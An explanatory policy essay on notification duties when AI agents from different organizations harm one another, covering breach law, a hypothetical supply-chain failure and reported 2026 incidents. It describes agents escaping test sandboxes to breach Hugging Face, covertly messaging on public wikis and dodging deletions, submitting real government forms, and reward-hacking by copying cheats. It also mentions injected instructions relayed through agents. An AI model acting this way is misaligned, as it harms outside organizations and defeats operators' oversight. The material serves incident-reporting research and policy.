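# Designing cross-organization incident notification for interacting AI agents

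## What incident notification is and what its terms decide

Incident notification means telling people or organizations about a problem that affects them so that they can act on it. For example, a hospital that loses patient files writes to the patients, and a payroll company that finds an intruder on its server calls the employers whose staff it pays. Laws in the United States since 2003, and later in Europe, have required such notices when personal data leaks. AI agents run by different organizations now create a similar need when they trade, exchange messages and act on one another's systems.

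An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents that draws on 23 experts, finds a small difference between agents and other AI systems that is important for anyone who has to describe an incident. An agent's failure unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, while a simpler system's failure may involve only one input and one output. Agents also combine tools, data sources and sub-agents while they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during development or testing, and people may first learn of the risk when they are told about the incident.

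A developer builds an agent or its underlying model, and a deployer runs the agent for the deployer's own purposes. One organization can do both. The counterparty is another organization whose agent deals with the deployer's agent. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) define agent incidents as events involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly cause harm. In one of their examples, an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, causing it to make unauthorized purchases. Investigating such an event requires activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep these and provide them on request. An agent's trace is the stored record of what it received, produced and did.

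A cross-organization agent incident is any event in which one organization's agent harms, or nearly harms, another organization or its systems. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent examples involving OpenAI and Anthropic, in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The owner of such a system may find signs of the access in its own logs, but someone else holds the trace that would explain it.

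### Notification, reporting, sharing and response

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute, compares three activities by purpose, timing, direction and key actors. Notifying affected parties is not one of the three, so the table below bases that row on breach notification law and the other rows on the slides.

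| Activity | Purpose | Timing | Direction | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Let those affected protect themselves | After discovery, promptly or by a deadline | One way under breach law, from the organization that knows to those affected | Breached organization; affected people and organizations |
| Reporting | Awareness and oversight | After the incident, within a defined window | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Regulators and oversight bodies |
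| Information sharing | Collective learning and prevention | Ongoing | Two-way or many-way | Industry, researchers, government |
| Incident response | Containment and repair | In real time, once someone has identified the incident | Two-way or many-way | Internal teams and affected parties |

One event can lead to all four. Suppose an intruder copies a shop's customer file. The shop's engineers lock the intruder out (response). The shop tells its customers to change their passwords (notification), files a form with the data protection authority (reporting) and, some weeks later, describes the intruder's method to other shops (sharing).

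The terms in the first two rows overlap in ordinary usage. The NIST slides describe reporting as a "formal notification" to a government body, and European law also refers to notifying the authority. The useful distinction is what the recipient can do. A customer or trading partner can block a card or cancel an order within minutes. An authority can investigate, spot a pattern across many cases and penalize, but it can seldom stop the loss that prompted the report. For the same reason, a shared exchange that collects incidents for its members to learn from belongs with reporting.

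Confusing information sharing, incident reporting and incident response can cause problems. NIST warns against information-sharing schemes that trigger reporting obligations by accident, presumably because companies will withhold warnings if they fear that sharing them will start a legal deadline. According to the slides, a reporting mandate also should not be treated as a substitute for the capacity to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, has a mandate to set up channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

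### Breach notification law

The first law of this kind was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), usually known as SB 1386, which took effect on July 1, 2003. The legislature passed it in response to a hack of the state controller's payroll database, which held personal and financial information on thousands of employees, including state legislators. According to the law firm Littler, the breach went unreported for several weeks after it was detected.

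The bill's findings concern identity theft, in which criminals use another person's details to open accounts, write bad checks or buy cars. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department had received 1,932 such cases in 2000, more than double the year before. The legislature found that victims "must act quickly to minimize the damage", so the law requires any state agency or business that owns computerized personal information to tell the California residents concerned when an unauthorized person has acquired it, or when there is reason to believe so. The duty covers only unencrypted data that combines a name with a social security number, a driver's license number, or an account number and its access code. The original text sets no number of days but requires notice "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", allowing time for police investigations and for working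 out the scope of the breach.

SB 1386 also requires some organizations to notify others. A business that keeps data belonging to someone else must notify the owner "immediately following discovery". This is stricter than the timing for notifying individuals, which makes sense because the owner cannot warn anyone until it knows. This clause is the closest the statute comes to a notice between the deployers of two agents.

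Other states followed, and 45 had such laws by the end of 2009, according to Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*. Alabama became the last of the 50 states to adopt one in 2018, according to Dempsey's *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, and the District of Columbia, Guam, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands have laws too. Which law applies depends on where the customer lives, so an Oregon retailer with Californian customers must follow California's rules for them. States differ mainly in what triggers notice. At least 25 require it once an outsider has probably acquired the data, while others require it only if harm to consumers can reasonably be expected. Deadlines have also become stricter. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) describes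 an amendment that since January 1, 2026 has given companies 30 calendar days from discovery to give notice. If the breached company does not own the data, the owner's 30 days begin only when that company tells it, so each company that has to pass on the news can add time.

Romanosky and colleagues give two main arguments for these laws. The first is "sunlight as a disinfectant", a phrase that goes back to the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis. Letters, call centers, free credit monitoring and lost customers all cost the notifying firm money, so the prospect of having to disclose gives every firm a reason to improve its security, even if it has never had a breach. The second is the "right to know", which lets people who receive a notice protect themselves by alerting a bank, closing an account or freezing a credit file. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari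 and colleagues, 2023) divides the aims into six, adding the chance to switch to a competitor, support for regulators' work, accountability, and collecting statistics.

Critics doubted both arguments from early on. Fred Cate, whom Romanosky and colleagues quote, argued that if breaches cause harm, a notice is too little and shifts the burden onto the victim, and if they do not, it is a needless expense. He also argued that people who receive too many notices stop paying attention to them. The laws did turn out to have a modest measured effect on identity theft. But whether a notice is too little depends on how much the recipient can do with it. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues point out that someone whose medical record has leaked can do very little with the news. A supplier that learns of a mistaken order before the trucks leave, however, can cancel it.

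The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, organizes notification duties by who receives the notice. It distinguishes the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, such as a cloud storage company, which handles the data on the controller's behalf.

- To the authority: under Article 33, *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the controller must give notice without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely. A late notice must state the reasons for the delay, and details may follow in phases.
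- To the individual: Article 34, *Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* (2016), requires the controller to tell people in plain language, without undue delay, when a breach is likely to put them at high risk.
- To the controller: a processor that becomes aware of a breach must tell the controller without undue delay. It owes no notice to the authority or to the people concerned.

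This creates three tiers of risk. In the lowest, an employee loses a well-encrypted laptop, but the key is safe and another copy of the data exists, so the controller doesn't have to notify anyone outside the organization. The controller must still record the breach so that the authority can later check the decision not to notify.

Sending the processor's notice through the controller delays the warning to the people affected, which matters when a password or card number has been stolen. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues call the choice debatable but give two reasons for it. The processor may not know who the people are, and a warning from a company they have never heard of may confuse them. The same problem arises with agents whenever a developer notices a fault and only the deployer knows whom the agent has been dealing with.

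The GDPR's notification rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring notice to authorities only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours, according to Clifford Chance's *EDPB and EDPS opine on bold changes* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities support both changes. In October 2026 the member states also agreed on 96 hours as their negotiating position, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The limit remains 72 hours until a final text takes effect.

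### Threshold, window and reciprocity

Anyone who drafts a notification rule has to settle three terms. The first is the threshold, which is the test for whether an event requires a notice. SB 1386 uses acquisition by an unauthorized person, and the GDPR uses degrees of risk. If the threshold is too low, recipients get a notice for every minor problem and stop reading before an important one arrives.

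The window is the time allowed between the start of the clock and the notice. A long window leads even organizations that obey the law to delay. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite evidence that American companies, on average, took all the time the law gave them before telling individuals. If the window is very short, the first notice may contain little beyond the fact that something happened, and NIST lists deadlines too short for thorough analysis as a pitfall.

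Reciprocity terms tie what an organization receives to what it gives. It may receive warnings, evidence, or protection such as a safe harbour, which is a rule that limits the penalty for those who report in time and in good faith. If the first company to report an incident gives its counterparty evidence for a claim against it and gets nothing back, both companies have reason to stay silent.

Breach law offers much guidance on notification thresholds and deadlines but very little on duties that run both ways. Under SB 1386 and Article 33, the company that stores the data must notify the company that owns or controls it, but neither text requires the owner or controller to tell the storage company what it knows. This one-way duty may be enough for a stolen database, since the storage company usually has most of the facts, but it works badly when each company has a different part of them.

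### A retailer, a supplier and a carrier

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's purchasing agent, a supplier's sales agent and a carrier's booking agent come from three different developers. On Monday the retailer needs 1,200 bottles of hand soap, which come twelve to a case. The purchasing agent mistakes bottles for cases and orders 1,200 cases instead of 100.

The sales agent accepts, reserves the stock and asks the booking agent for trucks. The booking agent has no room for a load that size on the day requested and tells both companies that it cannot confirm. The purchasing agent treats this reply as a failed order and sends the order again. The sales agent records a second order, bringing the total to 2,400 cases. Its software registers a surge in demand, so it offers a discount at 3,000. The purchasing agent, which has instructions to cut unit costs, accepts. The booking agent then finds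 enough trucks for the larger load, and the sales agent logs the confirmed transport as a sign that the demand is firm. By Wednesday the supplier has set aside 3,000 of the 4,000 cases in its warehouse for a customer that needs 100, and the sales agent has turned away a group of hospitals. If a warehouse clerk had queried the order on Monday afternoon, the same events would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

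The case is invented, but orders that grow as they move up a supply chain are a well-known problem, called the bullwhip effect. Researchers study it with the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory pass orders up a chain, and a small, brief change in customer demand causes large swings further up. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), teams of language-model agents consistently reproduced the effect, though their orders varied much less than those of human players. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that such agents can make different decisions from one run to the next even when demand and stock stay the same. Both papers study simulated chains, so while they make the soap order believable, they don't show how often real trade between companies goes wrong in this way.

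No intruder was involved and no personal data leaked, so neither SB 1386 nor the GDPR requires notice here. Newer AI-specific duties may or may not require it. Each company sees its own side of the exchange.

The retailer can see that it needed 100 cases, and its purchasing agent's trace shows where the unit changed from bottles to cases. It cannot see the supplier's stock, how the sales agent counted the repeated order, or the hospitals that went without supplies. It may not know that anything is wrong until the trucks arrive.

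The supplier can see the reservations, the discount and the customers it turned away. It doesn't know how much the retailer really needed, which is the one number that would expose the error. In the supplier's own records, the week looks like a good one for sales.

The carrier has two requests for trucks, the second much larger than the first. It can't see the order behind them or the warehouse, and it would lose money if the supplier canceled and the trucks ran empty.

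The three developers are even further removed from the incident. Each may hold technical logs for its own agent and may be able to check whether the same slip has occurred at other deployers, which no deployer can do alone. But a developer that sees only its own agent's messages cannot see the loop that the three agents formed. The supplier and the hospitals bear most of the harm, but the retailer holds the record that explains how it began.

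## What counts as an agent-to-agent failure

An agent-to-agent failure is an event in which an exchange between agents of different organizations leads to harm or a near miss. The exchange can be a message, an order, a file or an entry in a record that both agents read. One way to test a case is to ask whether the harm or near miss would have happened without the exchange. If the supplier's sales agent had never received the soap order, the retailer's confusion of bottles and cases would have remained a wrong number in its own software, and the hospitals would have had their soap.

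Cross-organization agent incidents are a wider category than agent-to-agent failures because they need only one agent. For example, one company's agent may get into a server owned by a company that doesn't use agents. The server's owner needs to know what the agent accessed or changed so that engineers can assess the damage. In an agent-to-agent failure, the counterparty also has to work out what its own agent did with the messages it received and what that agent promised others as a result.

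A data breach always involves personal data. If an agent causes one, for instance by copying a customer database, breach law applies as it would to a human intruder. But agents often buy, book and schedule for companies, and these tasks can go wrong without involving any personal data, as the soap order did.

An agent-to-agent failure is an event that has happened, or nearly happened, to particular organizations, whereas a software vulnerability is a flaw in a product that someone could exploit, even if no one has. The maker can often repair a vulnerability for every user at once, so people who find one usually tell the maker first and keep quiet until the repair is ready. With an agent-to-agent failure, there may be nothing to repair, because rules that are sensible on their own can cause a failure when they interact. For example, one agent may offer discounts when demand rises while another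 accepts lower unit prices.

US agencies use another category that is easy to confuse with these. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance that NIST and two US security agencies published in October 2026. Under that guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and so undermines the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. Unlike an agent-to-agent failure, which concerns two organizations, a control incident concerns an agent and its operator. An event can be both, but the soap order is probably only an agent-to-agent failure, because no agent in it undermined its operator's limits.

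### Hard cases

Agents can jointly cause harm even when each one follows its instructions, and this also counts as an agent-to-agent failure. Suppose the retailer's agent had ordered the right number of cases, and the supplier's agent had offered a discount for a larger order. The retailer's agent would accept, the supplier's agent would register rising demand and offer a further discount, and the cycle would repeat until the retailer had bought more soap than it could store. A definition that required a malfunction would exclude this failure, which neither company could find by examining only its own agent.

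A malicious instruction can also travel along a chain of agents. For example, an attacker hides a line of text in a product description, a manufacturer's agent copies the description into an offer, a wholesaler's agent forwards the offer, and a shop's agent reads the hidden line and pays a false invoice. This case counts because the wholesaler can warn everyone else who received the offer, regardless of who wrote the line. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance does not treat actions directed by an attacker as the primary cause of a control incident. That makes sense for studying how AI systems go wrong on their own, but the attacker's role matters less for notification. The case would not count if the shop's agent had read the line on the attacker's own web page, because no other organization's agent would have taken part.

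The soap order is a case of one agent accepting another's error. Each company could reasonably blame the other, since the retailer's agent got the unit wrong and the supplier's agent accepted an order twelve times too large. The definition does not assign blame. Whether the supplier's agent should have queried the order depends on the contract and on what the retailer usually buys, and lawyers could argue about that for months. If the duty to warn depended on the answer, the warning would come long after the soap was delivered.

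An event that causes no harm can still be a near miss, but the term needs a limit because software routinely rejects faulty messages. The federal guidance counts an event as a control near miss if it created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of an incident, and the same limit works here. If the warehouse clerk happens to query the soap order, only luck and attention prevent the harm, so the event is a near miss. If the supplier's software automatically refuses any order above a set size, the check worked as intended and no one needs to be notified. Many cases will fall between these two, and a rule has to specify which of them warrant a notice.

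### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented incidents of 2026 began in AI developers' own testing and training. The most serious one involved Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how Hugging Face announced that it had detected a significant breach carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. They had left the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and gone to Hugging Face for the test's answers. At the end of July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was still unknown how OpenAI had detected the breach and how quickly it had alerted those affected. OpenAI later published a technical report and let outsiders investigate (Fischer and Presta,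 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

OpenAI's agents had also been writing to public wikis, according to four outside researchers whose findings Willison (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents had web research tasks, apparently with a time limit, and left answers for one another on a dormant German wiki for software developers. A moderator noticed the edits and removed them as spam. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits within a week, and when the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names starting with ZZZ.

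The researchers published the story in September, and OpenAI confirmed it a day later (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company had stayed quiet for weeks. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew about the wiki even before the attack on Hugging Face, partly because visitors from its network addresses opened the wiki just before the edits stopped. This evidence is indirect, though it fits how suddenly the edits stopped.

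The disclosure of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three cases in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. In August, while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts the first search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

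In its September assessment, Anthropic also took back part of its July explanation, which had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It now concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said its wish to disclose quickly had limited the early analysis. A company can evidently say what happened well before it can say why, so an early notice should mark its explanation as provisional.

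The visa applications were a milder case. A Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, quote the department as saying that it processed none of them and its systems were never compromised. An Anthropic model also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers such cases without naming the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

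| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Who learned of it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | By mid-July | Hugging Face, by July 16 | The public: July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents on wikis | May 11 to July 2 | A wiki moderator, June 2 | The public: September 4 from researchers, September 5 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three test incidents | From April | Anthropic, July 24 | Affected organizations: notices sent July 27; the public: July 30 |
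| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January | Anthropic, August | Affected parties and the public: by September 9 |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, late September | State Department: October 8; the public: October 9 |
| False police tip | July | Anthropic, late September | Philadelphia police: early October |

In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before anyone discovered the incidents. The earliest of the first three went unnoticed for about three months, and the notices then went out within three days. Evidence of the fourth was in the files for about seven months before anyone noticed it. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the delay before discovery. The Philadelphia police complained about a gap of roughly two months that covered both detection and notice.

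OpenAI mishandled its notification after one of its agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then wrote to a general public inbox. It has since apologized and said that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Fischer and Presta also describe a test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Google told the public almost two months later, after a newspaper asked about it.

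Disclosure also led other organizations to investigate. Anthropic started its search because of OpenAI's announcement, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then checked whether OpenAI's agents had affected its sites. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikimedia found no sign that its systems or data had been compromised. It believes the activity came from OpenAI's agents but can't confirm this from its own records, which show only what the visitors did. OpenAI holds the traces that would settle whose agents they were.

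In nearly all of these cases, agents acted on another organization's server, web form or wiki page, and none of the cases is clearly an agent-to-agent failure. Anthropic found only one copy of Claude at work in each of its four incidents, and no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The wiki agents did exchange thousands of messages, but as far as anyone knows they all belonged to OpenAI, which could stop them all and read all their traces.

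Documented agent-to-agent failures therefore remain scarce. One reason may be that agents from different companies still deal with one another less often than they use websites. Another may be how these incidents were discovered. Developers store transcripts of their tests and can search millions of them, but when one company's agent places a mistaken order with another company, each company holds only half the record, and one of them may see the order as good business. We can't tell from the known cases how much each reason contributes.

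### A framework for agents that cross organizational boundaries

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to map the risks. It was written at the Gradient Institute, a research organization, for the Australian government's industry department. The report starts from the observation that some failures arise between agents, where no single organization's controls can reach them, and it sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

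Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent and can change or stop any of them, as when an insurer runs several agents in its claims department. Under federated governance, several organizations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace. No member can control the whole environment, and the members' differing incentives can cause failures. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority, often with unknown parties, and failures can appear across whole populations of agents.

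The soap trade would be federated if all three companies had joined a marketplace with common rules, and open if their agents had found one another on the internet. A marketplace can include a duty to warn in its terms and keep a list of contacts, but in an open environment a company may not know whom to contact. The wiki incident is harder to classify because one company governed all the agents, but they met on a public site that belonged to someone else.

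For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, or describe the gap if nobody can. They leave policy recommendations to others. They also exclude failures of single agents, so Anthropic's four incidents would fall outside their scope.

They acknowledge that they have little data. They chose risks based on the available evidence, not to provide a complete catalogue, and they list "evidence gaps in the failure-mode literature" among the problems on which their own controls depend. Setting a sensible threshold for notification requires knowing how often such failures happen and how bad they get, but few companies will share that information without a rule.

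### How a failure spreads from agent to agent

Experiments can fill part of this gap. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments run at Harvard Business School on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance.

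Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution failed. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to stop and report if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which was usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

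Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The "accepted" label caused much of this copying. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a rejected cheat still shows the next agent a method that works. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves.

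Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. No code carried an "accepted" label. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain all of the cheating, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

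The results on warnings are the most relevant to notification. When an honest agent named the faulty test in a chat message, the number of cheaters fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. But a note in the shared record, placed above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference. Timing, or at least the state of the record, also mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted. If companies' agents behave similarly, a warning should arrive before the counterparty's system confirms the mistaken order, and it should go somewhere the agent or its operator will read it.

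Vaid's results may not hold between companies. All the agents worked in one test setup, with no organizational boundary between them, on programming problems with a single kind of fault. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Most of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Companies that trade with one another seldom share their agents' full work, and cheating spread little when agents shared less. Of the fresh agents that received only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated on a new problem, slightly more than the 32% among agents whose predecessor had seen an empty record. Companies that exchange only orders and confirmations may therefore spread less cheating than teammates do. However, the warnings in these experiments went only to other agents, whereas a person at the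 supplier who reads a warning can cancel the order.

### Comparison with a data breach

Breach notification law is a useful model only to the extent that agent-to-agent failures resemble data breaches. A data breach mostly harms the people whose details leaked, and there may be millions of them, each facing a small risk. An agent-to-agent failure is more likely to cause larger losses at a few organizations and to harm third parties who had no agent in the exchange, like the hospitals. A counterparty can usually act on a notice because it has staff, logs and the power to cancel an order. The third parties are harder to reach, and the company that made the first mistake may never learn that they exist.

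In an agent-to-agent failure, each side holds only part of the record, as in the soap order, whereas one company usually has the evidence of a data breach. The 2026 incidents show some of this division, even though most had an agent on only one side. Hugging Face could see an attack on its systems, but OpenAI held the agents' traces. The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had seen nothing.

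A criminal can copy a database in minutes but then has to sell the data or use them against one person after another, which leaves some time for a warning. Agents act on one another's output straight away. Anthropic reports that the effects of one of its incidents reached 15 outside systems in about an hour. The soap order took three days to tie up most of a warehouse, partly because of the wait for trucks. The speed varies by trade, depending on how often the agents exchange messages and whether a person has to approve anything in between.

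A leaked diagnosis or date of birth can't be made secret again, or replaced the way a bank replaces a card number. Much of what agents do to one another's organizations is easier to undo, at least for a while. The wiki moderator could delete the edits, the State Department processed none of the applications, and a supplier can release reserved stock. Some harm is permanent from the start, or nearly so. Anthropic found that in one of its test incidents, a Claude model deleted a real company's records, which could be recovered only from a backup. More often, the harm can be reversed until a particular moment, such as when the truck leaves, the payment clears or the hospital runs out of soap. A notice can prevent most of the loss if it arrives before then, but a day later it may only help to explain what happened.

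## Duties and proposals that already cover agent incidents

Most laws on AI incidents require developers to report dangers from the most advanced models to a government office. They do little to help a supplier that needs to cancel an order before it ships. The table gives the terms of the main laws as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Who must tell whom | Threshold | Window | Maximum penalty | Status |
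|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest models tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incident": death, injury, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers tell the state | Same definition as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
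| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems tell national authorities | "Serious incident": death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by each member state | Due from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most high-risk rules to December 2027 or later |
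| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models tell the EU's AI Office | Serious incident; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| US federal process | Developers tell federal agencies | "Control incident" or control near miss | None fixed by statute | None fixed by statute | Begun in October 2026 |

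### State laws in the US

SB 53 covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its requirements apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), which leaves a handful of companies. A retailer that runs a purchasing agent on someone else's model has no obligations to the state under SB 53, whatever the agent does.

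A developer must report a "critical safety incident", and four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that a single incident will kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion.
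- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Earlier drafts set a lower threshold. Late amendments, listed in a California State Assembly bill analysis, limited some of these categories to events that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law's coverage is also narrow, and the findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need further legislation.

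Developers file their reports through a confidential portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If an agent breaks into a company's server, the company can therefore report the break-in itself, although it may not know whose agent it was. Every three months by default, large developers must also send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general enforces the penalties, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

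Arnold and Llerena point out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law. All three states have enacted their laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and California gives 15 days, but neither deadline applies to incidents below the threshold. Because the definition is the same, most of the incidents of 2026 would probably have fallen below the threshold in New York too.

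California has begun to reconsider its AI safety rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. Agencies can add rules, but only the legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident.

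### The EU AI Act

The EU has one set of duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the most powerful models. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, decide on credit or help run a power grid. The provider, usually the developer, must report a serious incident once it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. An agent that orders soap is not a high-risk system, so the retailer's mistake would fall outside Article 73 even if the rules already applied in full.

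Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. A code of practice sets specific deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the event and include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 also binds companies that don't sign.

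OpenAI has signed the code. After outsiders revealed that its agents had been writing to public wikis, the company said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what people intended. The Next Web argues that the code is such a standard. That seems only partly right, because the code categorizes incidents by kind of harm, and agents that leave notes on a dormant wiki may do very little harm while still revealing something worrying about the model.

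### The federal process in the US

Until the autumn of 2026, the federal government had no reporting system for AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found in mid-September that no federal law generally required developers to disclose dangerous model behavior that had not yet caused concrete harm. Under more general rules, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads customers about safety. One bill in Congress would require companies to report attempts by AI to evade human oversight.

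In October, Anthropic's disclosures prompted what Curi and colleagues call a White House reporting mandate, and NIST and two security agencies published their guidance on control incidents. The guidance's threshold is far lower than California's. An agent that escapes from a test environment has undermined its operator's limits, so the escape is a control incident even if nobody gets hurt. However, guidance carries no fines, and a future administration can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

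### The Hugging Face incident under these laws

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped test agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later told the outlet that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover all security incidents at AI companies.

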